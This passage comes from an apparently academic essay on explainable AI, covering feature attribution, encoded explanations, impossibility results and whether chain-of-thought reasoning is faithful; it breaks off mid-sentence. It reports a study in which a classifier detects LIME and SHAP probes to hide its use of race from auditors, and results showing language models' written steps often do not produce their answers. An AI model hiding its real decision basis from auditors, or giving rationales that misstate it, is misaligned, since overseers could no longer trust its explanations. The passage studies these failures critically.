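The explanation shows only πⱼ. It leaves out the feature's indirect effect on all the coefficients, which for tablet strength is the whole effect: 0 + 2 · 1 = 2.

A user who sees a zero for the strength will probably conclude that the strength doesn't matter, and a nurse who acted on that conclusion could give a patient twice the right dose. This risk remains even if none of the explanations in the table is wrong about how to share out the two grams, since a product has no correct division between its factors.

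Richman and Wüthrich (2021), in *LocalGLMnet*, propose a pseudo-linear network for tabular data and acknowledge that its predictions are typically not linear in the features. They argue that if the coefficients change smoothly, one can treat them as constant near a given input and read the model as linear there. The dose example shows that this can fail. Its coefficients (x₂, 0) change smoothly, but if the strength rises from 1 gram to 1.1, treating them as constant gives a dose of 2 grams instead of the correct 2.2. This misses the entire effect of the change, even though the error is small compared with the dose.

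In *Interpretable Mesomorphic Networks for Tabular Data*, Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2024) also generate a linear model for each input. They say this provides "free-lunch explainability" without losing the accuracy of black-box networks. A pseudo-linear model can represent any function, so accuracy need not suffer, but for the same reason its coefficients may be uninformative.

The algebra shows only that uninformative coefficients are possible, but training can also produce them. The naive PiNets, for example, predicted accurately from maps that looked random.

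### Concept leakage

Concept-based models can also have a simple last step, and their features have familiar names. Suppose a model has to tell apart two species of bird that both have red wings. Its score for the concept "red wings" is 0.9 for one species and 0.8 for the other. Both scores are correct, because anything above 0.5 counts as "yes". If the last step is

ŷ = 10 · (score for red wings) − 8.5,

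the result is 0.5 for the first species and −0.5 for the second. The model separates the birds perfectly by a property that they share. Researchers call this concept leakage, since information about the species has leaked into the score for the wings.

Rounding the concept scores to 0 or 1 would stop this leak. The network could still use a combination of rounded scores as a code, but it could only separate two birds with the same true concepts by getting at least one concept wrong. Developers could find such errors by checking the scores against labelled photographs.

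This check can't be used on self-explaining neural networks that learn their own concepts, because there are no labels to compare the concepts with. Lobet and Chiaromonte complain that these networks combine two black boxes, one for the concepts and one for the coefficients, while an ordinary network needs only one. PiNets avoid the black box for concepts by using features that the developer chose. This prevents concept leakage, but information can still leak through the coefficients.

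### Causing a prediction in the right way

Philosophers of action have a similar problem. Donald Davidson argued that a person's reason for doing something is also a cause of their doing it. But in "Freedom to Act" (1973) he described a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and danger. The climber knows that loosening his grip would achieve this, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement and would have been reasons for it, but he did not let go for those reasons. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Davidson concluded that a reason has to cause an act in the right way, and doubted that anyone could spell out what that way is.

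For models that select features, it is possible to be more precise. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, compare two probabilities of an answer y. One is the probability given only the values of the selected features. The other also takes into account that the selector chose those features. The explanation does not encode anything if the two are equal:

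P(y | values of the selected features) = P(y | values of the selected features, and the selector chose them).

In the digit example, a black corner pixel is almost no evidence of which digit the image shows, but the selector's choice of that pixel reveals the digit. The explanation is encoded because the digit's probability changes so much once we know the selector chose that pixel. The definition also covers the dominant selector, because the word "disappointed" makes a negative review more likely, and knowing that the selector chose the word makes it more likely still.

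An explanation that passes this test reveals all the informative features that the selector used, a property Puli and colleagues call "what you see is what you get". It may still be a poor one. For example, a selector that always chose the patient's hair colour would pass, because its choice would never depend on anything.

### Separating the selector from the predictor

Jethani and colleagues propose a training method, REAL-X, that prevents the predictor from learning a code. The predictor trains on randomly selected features, so the selection itself carries no information about the answer. The selector then learns to choose features from which this predictor can predict accurately.

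On the digits, REAL-X was right 93.8 per cent of the time, and EVAL-X identified 86.7 per cent of the digits from the pixels REAL-X selected. With pixels selected by the three methods that train both parts together, EVAL-X identified between 11.4 and 56.9 per cent. In every simulated case, REAL-X also found the feature that determines which others matter. The comparison by EVAL-X favours REAL-X, since the two train their predictors in the same way. But two radiologists also ranked the methods on 50 chest X-rays, by whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29.

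Even so, REAL-X may not prevent encoding when explanations have to be very short. Puli and colleagues give an example with three coin flips, a, b and c. If c is heads, the answer has a 90 per cent chance of matching a, and if c is tails, it has the same chance of matching b. An explanation that shows a when c is heads and b when c is tails hides the role of c. But if explanations can contain only one feature, EVAL-X gives this explanation the best possible score. They prove that without such a limit, the explanations with the highest EVAL-X score are never encoded.

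REAL-X has no fixed limit but subtracts a penalty for each selected feature. In the coin example, adding c to the explanation improves the predictor's average log-likelihood, REAL-X's measure of fit, by about 0.12, so the best explanation leaves c out if the penalty per feature is higher than that. Above about 0.25, the best explanation is empty. (These calculations are in neither paper.) Jethani and colleagues used penalties of 0.05 and 0.1 in their simulations, and REAL-X always found the hidden feature. A developer who raised the penalty to get shorter explanations could cause REAL-X to leave that feature out again.

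EVAL-X can also miss codes made of plausible words. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) tests explanations of film reviews made of words statistically associated with the model's answer, using nothing else from the model. With ten tokens (words or parts of words) per review, EVAL-X predicted the answer with 83.7 per cent accuracy, too high for the test to flag the explanations as encoded. This is much like Zheng and colleagues' disguised selector. EVAL-X checks whether the selected words predict the answer, and strongly negative words predict it whether or not the model relied on them.

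Puli and colleagues therefore developed another measure, STRIPE-X, which also estimates how much information the selector's choice adds beyond the values of the selected features. They prove that it ranks every explanation without encoding above every explanation with it. This may be too strict in practice, because it would rank the selector that always chooses hair colour above one that picks out nearly all the relevant symptoms but encodes a little extra information.

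Azzolin and colleagues propose a test for graph networks. It keeps the explanation, adds back different parts of the original graph, and checks whether the prediction changes. If a network highlights the green node but actually counts the red and blue ones, leaving out enough red nodes will change its answer. They tried the test on networks they had trained to give irrelevant explanations. The test rejected between 48 and 100 per cent of these explanations, depending on the network and the data, while several older measures rejected almost none on at least one dataset.

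The test can reject a good explanation if the altered graph is so unusual that the network behaves strangely. It also cannot detect irrelevant material in an explanation that contains all the real evidence, so one network in the study passed perfectly by highlighting the entire graph.

### Restricting the coefficients

The gradient penalty in self-explaining neural networks addresses the indirect effects in pseudo-linear models. When the features are the inputs themselves, the penalty is

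‖∇f(x) − π(x)‖,

the distance between the coefficients and the actual effects of small changes. For two tablets of one gram, these effects are 1 and 2, since another tablet would add one gram to the dose, and the dose rises by two grams for each extra gram of strength. The coefficients 1 and 0, which hide the strength, get a penalty of 2. The coefficients 0 and 2 get a penalty of 1. Training with the penalty would therefore tend to move the model away from the most misleading explanation in the table.

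The penalty cannot fully remove the problem, because the coefficients must also produce the right answer. Using the effects 1 and 2 as coefficients would give a dose of 1 · 2 + 2 · 1 = 4 grams instead of 2. With an intercept of zero, the closest coefficients that give the correct dose are 0.2 and 1.6, and their penalty is still about 0.9. For a differentiable model, the penalty can be zero everywhere only if doubling all the features doubles the score, leaving aside the intercept. But doubling both the number and the strength of the tablets quadruples the dose, so a developer would have to accept either some misleading coefficients or some wrong doses.

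Even a penalty of zero would guarantee only that the coefficients correctly predict the effects of small changes. This guarantee is useful because alignment alone does not provide it. But many of the changes people care about in an email or a patient's record are large, such as removing an attachment or learning that a test was positive.

The decoders in the better PiNets have a different restriction that makes it hard for a network to put its answer in an arbitrary place. But the rest of the photograph can still affect how strongly the network highlights a cat. The restriction also relies on the layout of an image, and table columns have no such layout. Lobet and Chiaromonte say that for tables, the normal second look is essential to keep each coefficient paired with its feature. The dose model uses one and still hides the strength of the tablets.

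A stricter design would let each coefficient depend only on its own feature. No feature would then affect another's coefficient, and a single curve could show everything that a feature does to the score. Neural additive models work this way, using a separate small network for each feature. Richman and Wüthrich object that this prevents the network from learning how features in separate parts interact. The objection applies to the dose, because the number of tablets times their strength can't be written as a function of the number plus a function of the strength. Additive models are therefore a good choice when the features have roughly separate effects, but they make errors when interactions matter.

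### Making the selector readable

Zheng and colleagues think the selector itself has to be interpretable. If people understood how it chose the words, they could see that it had worked out the answer first, and they could reject the selector. Selected words are easier to read than the numbers in an ordinary network's last layer, but the process that chose the words may be just as obscure.

Researchers trained two select-predict models on sentences from film reviews to see whether people can understand a selector by watching it. They replaced single words with synonyms, for example "story" with "narrative". When the prediction stayed the same, the selected words still changed in 34 per cent of cases for one model and 23 per cent for the other. In the less stable model, which was also the more accurate one, more than 70 per cent of the changes affected words other than the replaced one.

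The researchers also showed ten examples of a model's selections to graduate students who knew machine learning, then asked them to match further selections to the original and altered sentences. The students got 45 of 80 pairs right, and guessing would have given about 40. This suggests that users would struggle to notice a code by looking at examples. None of this shows that the models used codes, since a selector can be unstable for other reasons.

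The selector may make most of the decision itself, which is a problem for the proposal to make it readable. If people could understand a network that reads a whole review and decides whether it is positive, they would already have their explanation, and the selected words would add little. The proposal helps only if selecting the evidence is easier to understand than making the decision.

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a selector with no access to the task could act as a genuine summariser, because it would have no answer to encode. They wrote in 2020 that no existing model had this property, and they preferred to choose the highlighted words after the prediction. A selector without access to the task may, however, leave out evidence needed to perform it.

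Another option is to use readable rules for as much of the task as possible. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) combines a self-explainable graph network with a separate part that extracts rules people can inspect, and the model learns how much to use each. On the coloured graphs, a rule comparing the numbers of blue and red nodes would be enough. When no short rule can solve a task, the model still needs the graph network, whose selections are as hard to check as before.

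## Whether an explanation computed afterwards can be the true one

A model can compute its prediction from an explanation that still doesn't reveal the reason for the prediction. Lobet and Chiaromonte also claim that any post-hoc explanation is "necessarily a rationalization". If they are right, no improvement to LIME, SHAP or any similar procedure could make it identify what really produced a prediction.

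### Features that always move together

Suppose a hospital takes every patient's temperature with two thermometers that always agree. Let x₁ and x₂ be the readings, in degrees above the average patient's temperature. Three models of a patient's risk, 2x₁, 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂, will always agree on a patient's score. For a patient three degrees above average, all three return 6. While the thermometers agree, running the models on more patients can't show which readings each model uses. The difference matters because if one thermometer breaks, the models can give different scores for the same patient.

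An impossible patient would reveal it. If x₁ is 3 and x₂ is 0, the models return 6, 0 and 3. Whether SHAP can tell the models apart depends on whether it uses such inputs. Before SHAP reveals a reading, it needs stand-in values for it. It can choose values that fit what it has already revealed, so that the thermometers always agree, or it can take them from other patients at random. For the patient with two readings of 3, the scores are:

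| Model | Scores with realistic stand-ins | Scores with random stand-ins |
|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ | 3 and 3 | 6 and 0 |
| 2x₂ | 3 and 3 | 0 and 6 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |

Realistic stand-ins give all three models the same explanation, while random ones recover each model's formula. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither choice is better in general. The choice depends on whether the application needs an explanation that is true to the model, which random stand-ins provide, or true to the data, which realistic ones provide. A developer who wants to know whether a model uses weight or body mass index needs random stand-ins, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) explains.

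However, random stand-ins create patients unlike any in the training data. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) shows that when features are correlated, many of the inputs SHAP uses lie well outside that data, so the model has to extrapolate. Extrapolation is harmless for 2x₁, but a neural network's outputs for impossible patients may have little to do with how it makes predictions for real ones.

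The ambiguity limits only what one can learn from a model's behaviour on realistic inputs. Anyone who opens the file and reads "2x₁", even a year after the prediction, knows which thermometer the model uses.

### Heatmaps that ignore the network

Some post-hoc methods fail a much simpler test. An explanation of what a network has learned should change when that learning is removed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing the learned weights of trained image networks with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output, and comparing the heatmaps before and after.

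The heatmaps did not change for Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values on its way back through the network, or for Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps by Grad-CAM's. Both methods' heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without any access to the network. People had found these heatmaps convincing, presumably because a bird classifier could plausibly use a bird's outline.

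In another test, the researchers trained networks to memorise shuffled labels. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the network had learned nothing general about digits. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but passing is only weak evidence for a method, because a heatmap can depend on the network's weights and still mislead. Even so, the mixed results make it hard to defend a claim about all post-hoc explanations, since some clearly respond to what the network has learned and others don't.

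### Models built to deceive

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) used records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida, to build a classifier that predicted reoffending from race alone. They then added a detector, a random forest trained to distinguish real records from the altered ones that LIME and SHAP produce. The classifier used race when a record looked real and a made-up feature unrelated to race when it looked altered.

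LIME's top-ranked feature changed from race to the decoy for every held-out defendant. SHAP's changed for 84 per cent of them, or 67 per cent when the classifier used two decoys. The version designed to fool LIME still classified every held-out defendant by race, and the version designed to fool SHAP matched the race-only classifier for 91 per cent.

LIME's explanation was arguably accurate for the inputs it tested, because the classifier mostly ignored race on those inputs, but they were the wrong ones to test. An auditor who changed only the race in a real defendant's record would probably have seen the prediction change, because the detector would still have classified the record as real. The attack is a good reason not to rely on LIME or SHAP when the developer has something to hide. It is a weaker argument for aligned explanations, since a dishonest developer could also build a pseudo-linear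 model with innocent-looking coefficients.

### Scores that cannot predict the effect of a change

The best-known theoretical result holds even when the developer is honest. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study methods that are complete and linear. A complete method gives scores that add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. A linear method treats features separately whenever the model does. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along the path from a reference input to the real one, have both properties.

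Suppose someone sees only a feature's score and has to decide between two hypotheses about the model, for example that a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's chance of a loan, or that it would lower it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any rule the person might use,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Specificity is the worst-case chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the worst-case chance of rejecting it when the second is true. A coin flip achieves one half on both, and no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

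For example, suppose a model whose only feature is income gives an applicant a 0.6 chance of a loan, and its average prediction is 0.5. By completeness, the score for income must be 0.1, whether the curve relating income to the prediction is rising or falling at the applicant's income.

The theorem assumes that the model could be any of a wide range of functions, as a neural network could. It shows that misleading cases exist but doesn't show that training produces them, so the researchers also trained ten networks on each of several real datasets and tried to predict how the networks would respond to changes in a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables, but on images no method clearly beat guessing.

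This is strong evidence against a common use of SHAP, but it does not favour aligned explanations. The contributions in a pseudo-linear model can be just as misleading about the effects of changing a feature, as the drug example showed with the zero for the tablets' strength. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing those effects directly by changing the feature and running the model many times to see what happens, which is also a post-hoc method.

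A more recent impossibility result is about retraining. If developers train a model twice from different random starting points, one version may rely mostly on income and the other, equally accurate, mostly on the ratio of debt to income. A ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of them, unless it reports a tie. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" means that the ranking has no ties. They checked the proof by computer, and they found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets.

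A lender who tells rejected applicants that income was the main factor should worry about this instability. But Caraker and colleagues stress that SHAP correctly computes each model's Shapley values. If two models work differently, true explanations of them should differ too, and aligned explanations would be just as unstable.

### Why "later" does not mean "invented"

Investigators write their report on an aircraft crash after it happens, so the report played no part in the crash, but it can still be true. If the flight recorder shows that the crew shut down the wrong engine, the investigators will report that, and they would have reported something different if it had shown otherwise. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, by contrast, would probably have praised the stockings in the same way whether or not the stockings' position had influenced them.

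An explanation is therefore a rationalisation if it would have been the same whatever had produced the decision, and it does not matter when the explanation was computed. By this test, Guided Backpropagation produces rationalisations. LIME's explanations of the husky classifier seem to pass, because LIME would probably have given different explanations for a classifier that ignored the snow.

Lobet and Chiaromonte could object that a crash has a cause to find, while most networks have no intrinsic attributions. This is a good objection to methods that claim to recover one true score per feature. In the drug example, there is no correct way to divide the dose between the number of tablets and their strength. But every prediction has a cause, because a computer carried out a definite series of operations to make it. We can make true statements about those operations without scoring each feature.

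Their formal definition is also more lenient than their claim. Read strictly, the intrinsic condition rules out LIME even when it returns the right weights. But the May 2026 definition calls an explanation perfectly aligned if its attributions equal the model's own, "even if attributions are estimated post hoc". For an ordinary linear model, such a match is easy to get. With three features, it takes four runs. The first sets every feature to zero, and its output is the intercept. Each of the other three sets one feature to 1 and the rest to zero, and subtracting the intercept from the output gives that feature's weight.

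So "necessarily" is too strong. Lobet and Chiaromonte also make the weaker claim that a post-hoc method is unlikely to find the model's own attributions, and for pseudo-linear models this is usually right. The three film-review models weight "superb" and "moving" differently but always give the same predictions, so no procedure that only runs them could tell them apart. An explainer has to look inside such a model or limit itself to claims that can be tested from the model's behaviour.

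### Choosing the evidence after the decision

Jacovi and Goldberg propose a method of the latter kind, called predict-select-verify. A predictor makes a decision from the whole text. A selector then chooses some of the words, and the predictor runs again on those words alone. If the decision is the same, those words become the explanation; otherwise, the selector chooses again.

They accept that "rationalization" is a fair name for this but still think it is more honest than select-predict. A select-predict model presents the selected words as the basis of the decision, even though the selector may already have decided and chosen words to match. Predict-select-verify correctly presents them as evidence for a decision already made. The method also loses no accuracy, because it makes the decision from the full text.

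The check guarantees that the predictor would make the same decision from the selected words alone, but not that those words include everything that mattered, and Jacovi and Goldberg don't claim that it does. In the film review, "superb" would pass without "moving". The check can also pass a misleading choice. Suppose the predictor classified the review of the Iranian film as negative because of the word "Iran", but would also have done so from "disappointed" alone. The selector can no longer cause the decision, but it could show only "disappointed" and pass, leaving out the embarrassing part of the evidence.

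The predictor must also handle fragments of text, which are unlike the reviews it normally processes. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore include randomly highlighted texts in its training. Even then, many different selections may pass, so Jacovi and Goldberg suggest choosing one that answers a contrastive question. "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" explains why Elmo drank water rather than nothing, but not why he chose water over tea. Similarly, words that show why a news article counts as business rather than sport may not show why it counts as business rather than politics.

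### Proving that some features fix the output

Predict-select-verify checks a single altered input, the one that contains only the selected words. A formal abductive explanation covers all of them at once. It is a set of features that, if they keep their present values, guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. In symbols, a set S explains the prediction f(x) if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ that agrees with x on S.

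The set is minimal if removing any feature from it breaks the guarantee. Researchers have applied this idea to machine learning since at least *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018).

Such an explanation can disagree completely with SHAP. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give the example of a small tree with two yes-or-no features:

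| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

For the input in the top row, x₁ = 1 is enough to fix the output at 1, so the formal explanation is x₁ alone. But SHAP gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 0.25. Revealing x₁ first raises the expected output from the average of 0.75 to 1, while revealing it after x₂ lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1, so the two effects cancel out.

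Létoffé and colleagues regard the zero as a flaw in SHAP. The zero is the correct value of the average that SHAP is defined to compute, but a user who took it to mean that x₁ didn't matter would be badly wrong. The formal explanation is much harder to misread in this way.

A prediction can have several minimal explanations. In the film review, suppose that other inputs differ only in which words are missing. "Superb" is then one minimal explanation and "moving" is another. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of features that could change the prediction if they varied, which here is "superb" and "moving" together. Giving a user all the explanations of both kinds would show that either word is enough and that neither is needed. No single list of scores can show this.

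The difficulty is how much computation the proof takes. Checking one feature at a time is feasible for small models, but it is not safe to combine the results. Either "superb" or "moving" can vary without changing the prediction, but not both at once. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) handles this by calculating limits on how far each pixel could move a network's output. Suppose the strongest rival label is at least 3 points behind, and changes to three pixels could close the gap by at most 1, 1 and 0.5 points. Together they could close it by at most 2.5, so all three can safely be left out of the explanation. The pixels that remain after many such steps form the explanation.

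The limits are conservative, so the guarantee holds, but the explanation may include unnecessary pixels. Boumazouza and colleagues report the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a fairly deep image network, on the small photographs in CIFAR-10. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) reduces the computation differently, by starting from a much smaller version of the network and refining it only as far as the proof requires.

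For images, the guarantee usually covers only small changes. An explanation might prove that certain pixels guarantee the label "7" as long as no other pixel's brightness changes by more than some small amount. The proof doesn't cover larger changes, such as an added stroke. A formal explanation also lists only feature values. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) describes a classifier whose prediction stays the same as long as two features are equal, and a list of their current values doesn't show that simple rule.

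Finally, these proofs describe what a model computes but not how it does so, which is why the three film-review models have exactly the same formal explanations. This is fine for many purposes. A doctor who learns that three test results determine the network's diagnosis, whatever the other results are, has learned something true and useful without knowing how the network computes it.

### Changing the inside of a network

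Researchers can test a hypothesis about what a component inside a model does by changing the component's value while the model is running and checking whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. Accident investigators can't do the equivalent, because they can't fly the aircraft again with one part replaced.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. When the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", they found that components associated with the word "rabbit" were active before the second line began. They suspected that the rhyme was already fixed. When they suppressed those components, the second line ended in "habit". They then inserted components for other rhyme words in a sample of 25 poems, which succeeded in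 70 per cent of cases.

It would be strange to call this explanation a rationalisation just because it came after the model's prediction. It led to a risky forecast of what the model would do under conditions nobody had tried, and the forecast was mostly right.

A successful intervention shows that the component made a difference in the cases tested. It doesn't show what else contributed, and the 30 per cent of failures suggest that something else did. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

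*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes further problems. Changing one component often affects several behaviours, the same change may work on one input and fail on a similar one, and different components can seem to control the same behaviour. Researchers may also mislabel a component. For example, suppose a translation model learns from texts in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors, and one of its neurons makes the Spanish translation masculine. The neuron might detect doctors, in which case the model is biased, or it might detect men, in which case the model is only following Spanish grammar. Intervening on the neuron would confirm that it controls the translation's gender, whichever description is right. Only sentences that separate the two descriptions, such as one about a man with another job, can show which is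 correct.

This is the thermometer problem inside the network, and we can solve it the same way, by finding inputs on which the two hypotheses disagree. Such inputs are easier to find here because some men are not doctors, whereas no patient has two different temperatures at once.

Post-hoc interventions can also help explain aligned models. A PiNet's coefficients show how it added up its score, but not how its encoder and decoder computed those coefficients. Finding out whether the network used the litter box to locate the cat requires removing the box from the image or altering the components that respond to it.

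### Explanations as useful idealisations

These methods support the case for post-hoc explanations by producing true statements about a model. The philosopher Will Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends even post-hoc explanations that are partly false. LIME explains a network by fitting a linear model that works in a completely different way, and critics conclude that it can offer only rationalisations. Fleisher replies that science also relies on partly false models. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as points that don't attract each other, but it helps people understand real gases because it leaves out details that barely matter and keeps the relation between pressure, volume and temperature. LIME's linear model could likewise leave out a network's complications and keep the features that matter most near one input.

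This reply to the objection in principle seems right, because if false assumptions were enough to disqualify an explanation, they would also disqualify many explanations in physics.

The best response is to ask how users know that an idealisation is good. Engineers know that the ideal gas law works badly at high pressures and low temperatures, and they can measure the error. A doctor usually has no such knowledge about a LIME explanation. Checking how well the linear model fits the altered inputs is not enough, because in Slack and colleagues' attack LIME could fit those inputs well and still fail to reveal that the classifier's predictions for all real defendants were based on race. Emily Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees with Fleisher that falsehood alone is no objection, but argues that researchers have to evaluate each method's distortions. She finds that leading feature-importance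 methods fall short.

*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) proves a related result about explanations that serve as simplified models of the data. If such an explanation is systematically wrong about some group of cases, its error grows as that group becomes more common, even while the true model stays accurate. A simplification that was harmless in one hospital could therefore mislead doctors in another where more patients belong to that group.

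Fleisher's defence thus works best for explanations whose limits are known, because a doctor who doesn't know them can't tell a helpful simplification from a misleading one. A developer could test a LIME explanation on real records that resemble the patient's, then report how often it correctly predicts the network's answer and for which kinds of patient it fails.

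## Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain its answers in ordinary sentences, which most people find easier to read than a list of scores. It generates both the explanations and the answers one token at a time. It can give a justification after its answer, such as when a doctor describes a patient, the model replies "high risk", and the doctor asks why. In a chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate steps before giving its answer.

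A justification that a model writes after its answer does not meet the conditions for alignment, and deleting it would leave the answer unchanged. The same network writes both, which is a closer connection than LIME has to the models it explains, but the justification is not part of the computation that produced the answer. It is readable, but a sentence like "the patient's age was the main concern" does not quantify how much age contributed to the result.

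### Why a chain of thought is not aligned

A chain of thought does come before the answer, and the model reads it before answering. If x is the question, c the chain of thought and F the whole network, the answer is

ŷ = F(x, c).

Alignment would require F to be a simple operation, but F is a network with billions of learned numbers. F also has access to the question, x, so it can work out the answer from x and ignore the written steps.

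Researchers can test whether a model's written steps produced its answer by changing those steps. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cuts chains of thought short or adds mistakes to them, then checks whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably reached the answer some other way. According to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), the results varied widely, and larger models tended to rely less on what they had written.

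Free text makes such tests hard to score, because it is often unclear what answer the altered text implies. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, avoided this problem by choosing tasks in which the written steps determine the answer exactly. In one task, a model grades a student's chemistry answer by marking six to eight statements true or false, each worth a certain number of points, and then gives the total. The researchers changed some of the marks, returned the edited list to the model and asked for the grade again. They did this with twelve models on four tasks. The averages over all twelve are:

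| Task | Written steps | Answer matches the steps, % | Answer matches before and after the edit, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | Marked statements | 63 | 46 |
| Checking factual claims | Answers to sub-questions | 70 | 46 |
| Checking statements about a table | Database query | 29 | 22 |
| Predicting a program's output | Value of each variable at each step | 46 | 23 |

The largest model, with 235 billion parameters, had one of the biggest drops. Its predictions of program outputs matched its own steps in 74 per cent of cases, but they matched both before and after the edit in only 16 per cent. Presumably it could work out the output from the program itself and didn't need the steps.

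The models mostly followed edits that introduced mistakes more readily than edits that corrected them. This suggests that they weren't ignoring edits just because they had noticed a false step, as a person might sensibly do with their own notes. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the corrections were all on problems the model had got wrong, which were probably harder. Telling the models to treat the edited steps as the ultimate truth had mixed effects. For one model with 8 billion parameters, it raised the figure for chemistry from 52 to 63 per cent and lowered the figure for factual claims from 31 to 21 per cent.

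Another way to prevent the shortcut is to hide the question from the model that answers it. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, studied pipelines in which one model writes an explanation and a second model answers from only the explanation and the answer choices. They argue that this works badly for questions that require common sense. For example, the question might be what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, with the choices "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The explanation "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" was written to accompany the question, which the second model never sees.

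Hiding the question lowered accuracy from 90 to 85 per cent on one version of this dataset and from 81 to 69 per cent on another, even with explanations written by people. With explanations from the first model, accuracy fell to 53 and 45 per cent. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that the first model has to select an answer, at least implicitly, before it can write an explanation for it. The pipeline therefore has the same weakness as select-predict models, whose selectors can determine the answer and pass it on. The second model also retains information from its own training, and *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022) warns that a language model may answer from such information rather than from the text it is given.

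### Running the written steps

The steps and the answer are connected more reliably if a separate program, rather than the language model, computes the answer from the steps. In *Logic-LM* (2023), a language model translates a problem into a formal language, and a logic solver computes the answer. Similarly, in Faithful Chain-of-Thought, which *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* describes, the model translates the question into a programming language such as Python, and ordinary software runs the code.

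*Logic-LM* describes this reasoning as faithful if the translation is correct. Alignment doesn't require a correct translation, because even when the model mistranslates the problem, the solver computes its wrong answer from that translation, and a reader can find the mistake there.

*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to write computational graphs, which are lists of numbers and operations that show which results feed into which. Suppose Anna has 12 apples, buys twice that many more and gives away 5. The model writes the numbers and operations for 12 × 2 = 24, 12 + 24 = 36 and 36 − 5 = 31, and a program fills in the results. This comes very close to alignment, because the program has no access to the question and each operation is simple. However, a graph with 18 operations takes some effort to follow.

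Somov and colleagues made a similar change, having eight models pass the written steps to a program instead of working out the answer themselves. This removed most of the gap in their tests, and in most cases the difference between the two percentages fell below 3 points. They conclude that much of the original gap came from the difficulty of the calculation. This is plausible for adding up chemistry marks, but the change also prevented the models from answering directly from the question. The results for program outputs suggest that this mattered too, because the models that were best at code had ignored the steps the most.

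An experiment by Senatorov and colleagues shows how often a model's own answer can disagree with the steps it wrote. They gave the four operations in school arithmetic problems new meanings, stated in the prompt. For example, "+" might mean "add, then subtract 2", so that 12 + 24 is 34. The models wrote the steps as a graph, then gave their own answer. For one model with 4 billion parameters, running the graph gave the right answer in 44.3 per cent of cases, but the model's own answer was right in only 0.2 per cent. In 42.0 per cent of cases, it gave the answer that ordinary arithmetic would produce. This happened even though the training rewarded answers that matched the graph.

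Senatorov and colleagues conclude that the model had memorised the original answers. It may instead have read its own graph but done ordinary arithmetic on it, which would give the same numbers. Either way, someone who trusted the written answer because the graph beside it looked right would have been wrong nearly every time.

Executing the steps has drawbacks. Across four small models, graphs gave the best average accuracy on four of five datasets. On competition mathematics, however, graphs reached only 19 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for models trained to reason in free text. Senatorov and colleagues attribute part of this difference to memorised solutions, which help free-text reasoning more. They also accept that many tasks, such as judging the tone of a letter, do not break down into defined operations.

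Running the steps also does not show why the model wrote them. Suppose a bank's model writes the rule "reject if income is below $31,000", and a program applies it to reject an applicant who earns $30,900. The rule produces the rejection. But if the model chose $31,000 because of the applicant's name, the rule is an encoded explanation, and running it makes the decision look more principled than it was.

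### Predicting answers to related questions

Most people who use language models get explanations in free text, with no program to run them. Such explanations could still be informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will answer related questions. In their test, a model reads a description of, say, a patient, predicts whether the patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model sees this answer and a similar patient, who differs in at most two respects, and has to guess what the first model will predict. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

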